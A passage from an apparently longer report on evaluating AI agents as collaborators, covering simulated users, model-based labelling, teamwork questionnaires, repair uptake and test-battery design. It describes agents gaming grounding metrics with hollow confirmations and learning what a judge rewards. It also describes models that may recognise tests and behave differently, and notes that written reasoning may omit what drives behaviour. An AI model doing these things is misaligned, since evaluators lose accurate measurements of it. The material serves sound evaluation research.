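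Some of these habits make an agent look better than it is. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated one often gives a full name, email address, order number and date at once. A simulated user who is too clear leaves the agent little to misunderstand, and one who is too patient puts up with repeated questions or mistakes. These habits hide failures of grounding in particular, because the agent has fewer occasions to ask for clarification or repair a misunderstanding.

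Other errors make an agent look worse. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user sometimes failed to pass on requirements. In τ-bench, agents succeeded less often with models trained to imitate users than with people, probably because those models were bad at following their role. Since simulation errors can raise or lower an agent's score, a tester can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

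The result also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That 8.9-point difference is larger than the two points that separated the best two models in SWE-INTERACT.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how many of five runs with a simulated user had succeeded, from none to all five, so the agent's average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With people in the US it was 45.2%, but larger differences at particular levels partly cancelled out in that average. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks it had always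 failed in simulation. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs (60%), its success rate with people was 39.0%.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones. But some of this pattern would appear even with perfect simulated users. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks may have been classed as hardest by chance. Using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to measure success would have avoided this.

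The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Everyone worked from the same 18 tasks, so luck in sorting the tasks doesn't explain the differences between groups. A simulated user that roughly matches the agent's average success rate with one group can therefore overestimate its success rate with another by more than ten percentage points.

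The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with about 24% of the failures with people, where the user was more often the source. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might fix the agent's technical mistakes and miss its trouble with ambiguous requests.

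Both studies show that simulated users differ from people, but those people were following written instructions to play customers. Someone with a real parcel to return knows what they bought and cares about getting the money back, so they may make fewer mistakes and be less patient than a participant.

### Can varied simulated players help?

*CollabBench* (2026) tries to make simulated partners less alike. Its researchers gave language models different personalities by setting each of the Big Five traits, such as openness, to low, medium or high. The models played two cooperative games, one about fetching household objects and the other a version of Overcooked, and the researchers turned recurring patterns in their behaviour into player profiles. With these varied partners, the household game took 9.3% more steps than with a standard partner, and scores in the Overcooked game were 23.1% lower.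 Testing an agent with only the standard partner would have overstated its performance.

The simulated players can be varied without being realistic. To test their realism, the researchers grouped the profiles into five types and checked whether each type's scores made sense. Hesitant and uncommunicative players did worse, as expected, but this doesn't show that people play in these ways. A study with 15 people gives more direct support for training with the simulated players. When paired with a person in the household game, a small Qwen model trained this way finished in fewer steps than the untrained version.

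Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can make it less like one. Zhou and colleagues score simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resemble people, based on behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings given afterwards. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers, some of its habits became more human but others became less so, and its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

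The behavioural part of this score compares averages, so a simulated user could score well by being moderately polite every time, even though real customers range from curt to effusive. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour instead. This comparison is a better check for tests of grounding, because the users an agent misunderstands are often the unusual ones.

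### Labels made by language models

Researchers usually check a model's labels by having people label a sample of the same messages. They often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters most for rare acts. Suppose a human coder labels 3 of 100 messages as clarification requests and a model labels none. They agree on 97% of the messages, but the agreement expected by chance is also 97%, so kappa is zero.

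Agreement between people is a reasonable target for a model judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether models' replies break rules about undesirable behaviour. Its model judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (kappa was 0.71 between the model and people, and 0.76 between pairs of people). The table shows how much agreement varies with what the model judges.

| Source | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
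|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply breaks a stated rule | κ = 0.71 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) | Whether an agent's step involves retrieval, planning or reasoning | κ = 0.43, 0.22 and 0.14 |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) | How guarded or deferential a single reply is | r = 0.60 and 0.14 |
| *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) | Quality of written and of visual work | ρ = 0.79 and −0.26 |

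Here r and ρ are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Some samples were small. The check of agents' steps used one person and 56 steps, and *EnterpriseClawBench* had people score only 24 pieces of work of each kind. Even so, a good result for one kind of judgement clearly doesn't carry over to another.

Two models can agree with each other but not with people, so their scores still need to be checked against people's. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave to visual work had a correlation of 0.87, but Sonnet's scores bore little relation to people's. Models may make the same errors. Averaging can help if the errors are random, and in the study of 25 models, agreement with people was substantially higher for each model's average than for single replies. A tester can therefore sometimes trust labels to compare models, but not to find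 where a conversation went wrong.

Measurements of grounding are least reliable at distinguishing clarification requests from follow-up questions. In their 2023 study of GPT-3.5, Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4 to label messages. Its F1 score for clarification requests, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.40 when it was given no examples and rose to 0.85 with examples. People found the distinction difficult too. In the later study of chat logs, most of the early disagreement between the human coders was about these two acts, and their kappa of 0.71 was measured after they had discussed the disagreements and relabelled the messages.

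Even an accurate labeller can distort the count of a rare act. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 messages are clarification requests, and the labeller catches 80% of them but also wrongly labels 2% of the other messages as requests. The labeller will report about 36 requests, more than half of them wrong. If a second model makes 40 requests in 1,000 messages, the labeller will report about 51. The second model's reported count is only 1.4 times the first's, although it makes twice as many requests.

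A random sample for checking the labels will contain few rare acts. With seven clarification requests, as in the check for the chat logs, an estimate that the labeller catches 80% of them has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 100 requests, the margin is about eight points. Testers should therefore search for extra examples of rare acts and have people label both these and a random sample.

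### Feeling like a team

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, published in April 2026, introduces two questionnaires that ask people directly about their experience. People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate how well a partner cooperated in a single piece of work. The researchers based its items on eight characteristics of a good partner in joint-activity theory, such as being observable, reliable and directable. In one item, people rate from 1 to 6 whether they felt that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

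The researchers tested the scales on 409 people in three settings. Ninety-four students played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Another 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, and 133 drivers used the cooperativity scale to rate Tesla's trip planner. The table shows the average ratings from the card game. The last column gives Cronbach's alpha, averaged over the studies that used each scale. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a scale's items correlate, up to a maximum of 1.

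| Scale | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Trained agent | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| Teaming: the partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| Teaming: oneself | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.55 |

Most of the scales ranked the partners in the order the researchers had predicted, but the scale on which people rated their own contribution did not. People thought they had contributed about the same amount whoever they played with, perhaps because Hanabi gives players no way to opt out of cooperating. A tester can't use these answers to find out who worked to keep the pair on track.

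The students learned whether their partner was human after playing but before rating it, so their opinions of machines may explain part of the small gap between the human and the rule-based agent. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. The cooperativity scores also correlated with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74 on average), so a high score may partly reflect how capable the partner seemed.

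The researchers dropped one of the cooperativity scale's original 15 items, which asked whether the partner could tell that the two had different approaches to the goal. It fitted poorly with the other items, and people were unsure how to answer it. Dropping it was a sensible way to make the scale more consistent, but it was also one of the items that came closest to measuring common ground. People may have been unsure because they often can't tell from a conversation whether their partner has noticed a difference.

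The scales measure how cooperation feels, and the researchers say that future studies should link the scores to task performance and errors. The two will probably not always match. Partners can misunderstand each other without noticing, as the airline crew did, and people who worked with a legible robot arm later described its indirect movements as predictable. In the *CollabBench* study, two trained versions of the agent helped people finish in fewer steps than the untrained one, but people found the version trained only for efficiency cold and rated it much lower for trustfulness and empathy.

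Objective scores also have faults. In τ-bench, a program checks whether the final database exactly matches the expected one. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. A customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, and the program may reject an acceptable solution. Testers should report both results and examine the cases where the two differ.

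### Confirmations without understanding

If developers train models to score well on a measure of grounding, the models may learn to produce whatever the measure counts. An agent can write "got it" after every instruction and repeat the user's words without using the instructions to decide what to do. An AI matcher that routinely confirms every choice gives its partner no evidence of understanding. In the chat logs, Shaikh and colleagues found that models acknowledged too much, which they say gives a false sense of understanding.

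During training, *CollabBench* rewarded the agent each time it chose to send a message. That reward alone would encourage pointless messages, so a model judge also scored whether each step was helpful, trustworthy and empathetic. This reduces the reward for pointless messages, but an agent can also learn what the judge scores highly, and *CollabBench* describes preventing this as an open problem.

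*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that many benchmarks record everything an agent does but score only the final result. Few measure whether an agent notices and recovers from mistakes. A tester with the full record can check whether a repair changed the agent's later actions.

Suppose a user tells an agent early in a task that "the client" means the hospital, not the insurer. Several steps later, with no reminder, the agent has to address an invoice. The tester runs the task with and without the correction and calculates

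repair uptake = share of correct later actions with the correction − share without it

| Agent | Confirms the correction | Correct invoices with it | Correct invoices without it | Repair uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

Counting only confirmations would make A look like the better partner, although the correction barely changed what it did. B often uses the correction without saying so, which leaves the user unable to tell that it worked until the invoice appears. The tester should therefore report both whether each assistant confirms the correction and whether it uses it.

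A similar test works for shared vocabulary. One person and the agent agree to call a spiral piece "the snail", while another person uses the same name for a round piece. Each person then asks the agent to move the snail. An agent that only repeats the word can't tell which piece each person means.

An agent could still score well on repair uptake by obeying every correction. The test should therefore include some wrong corrections, which the agent should question. In the maze game, a copy of Grok 3 accepted a wrong correction even though its own map contradicted it. The test should also include corrections that apply only once, such as an instruction to send this month's invoice to a different address, to check whether the agent wrongly applies the change to later invoices.

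### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure may not carry over to tests of teamwork, and a model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily act on it. But testers can't assume that a leading model will mistake a test for ordinary work.

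Tests of common ground may be especially easy for a model to recognise, because few users ask an assistant to match tangrams and simulated customers write differently from real ones. A model that identifies a task as a likely test of teamwork might ask more questions and confirm more often than it would in ordinary use, which would inflate most of the measures described so far.

A tester can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same misunderstanding in an obvious puzzle and in a realistic project with ordinary files and an ordinary user. If the model repairs the misunderstanding much more often in the puzzle, the puzzle score is a poor guide to its behaviour at work, although a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The tester can also compare how often the model asks for clarification in the test and in logs of similar real work,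 with the users' permission. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is less reliable, because the model can leave out things that affect what it does.

### Specification for a test battery

A sound battery combines several instruments, so that a fault in one doesn't determine the verdict.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Partners | People from the groups who will use the system, working by text if that is how they will use it. Simulated users based on models from at least three developers, for wider coverage. In some sessions, a new partner takes over halfway through. |
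| Tasks | Easy and hard tasks from each kind of work, in which each partner knows something the other needs. They include planted misunderstandings, some wrong corrections and a changed instruction, and at least one task lasts long enough for early agreements to matter later. |
| Measures | Quality of the result, each partner's time and effort, private forecasts in both directions, repair uptake, and success after an interruption. A questionnaire comes last. The tester reports each measure separately. |
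| Baselines | Two people doing the task through the same channel, the person alone, the AI alone with all the information, and the AI with a partner who only tells it to carry on. |
| Labels | Two people label a random sample and at least 100 examples of each act that matters. The tester reports agreement for each act, both between the people and between them and the model. |
| Sample size | Enough sessions to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision, fixed before the test begins. |

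For a comparison of two models' success rates, the number of independent sessions needed with each model is roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average success rate and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If p is 50%, detecting a difference of 20 points takes 100 sessions per model, and detecting 10 points takes 400. With 15 sessions per model, the tester could reliably detect only a difference of about 52 points.

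Sessions with the same person aren't independent, because some people do better than others whichever model they use. If each person does m sessions and the results of any two have a correlation of r, the tester should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four sessions each and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 sessions per model become 640, which takes 160 people. Having the same people work with both models, on different tasks and in random order, usually reduces the number of people needed because each person's skill affects both scores.

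Few teams have the resources to test every model with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each kind of work and a range of difficulty. The tester then reports whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. The models that people test should include some that did badly in simulation, to check whether the simulated users underrated a good partner.
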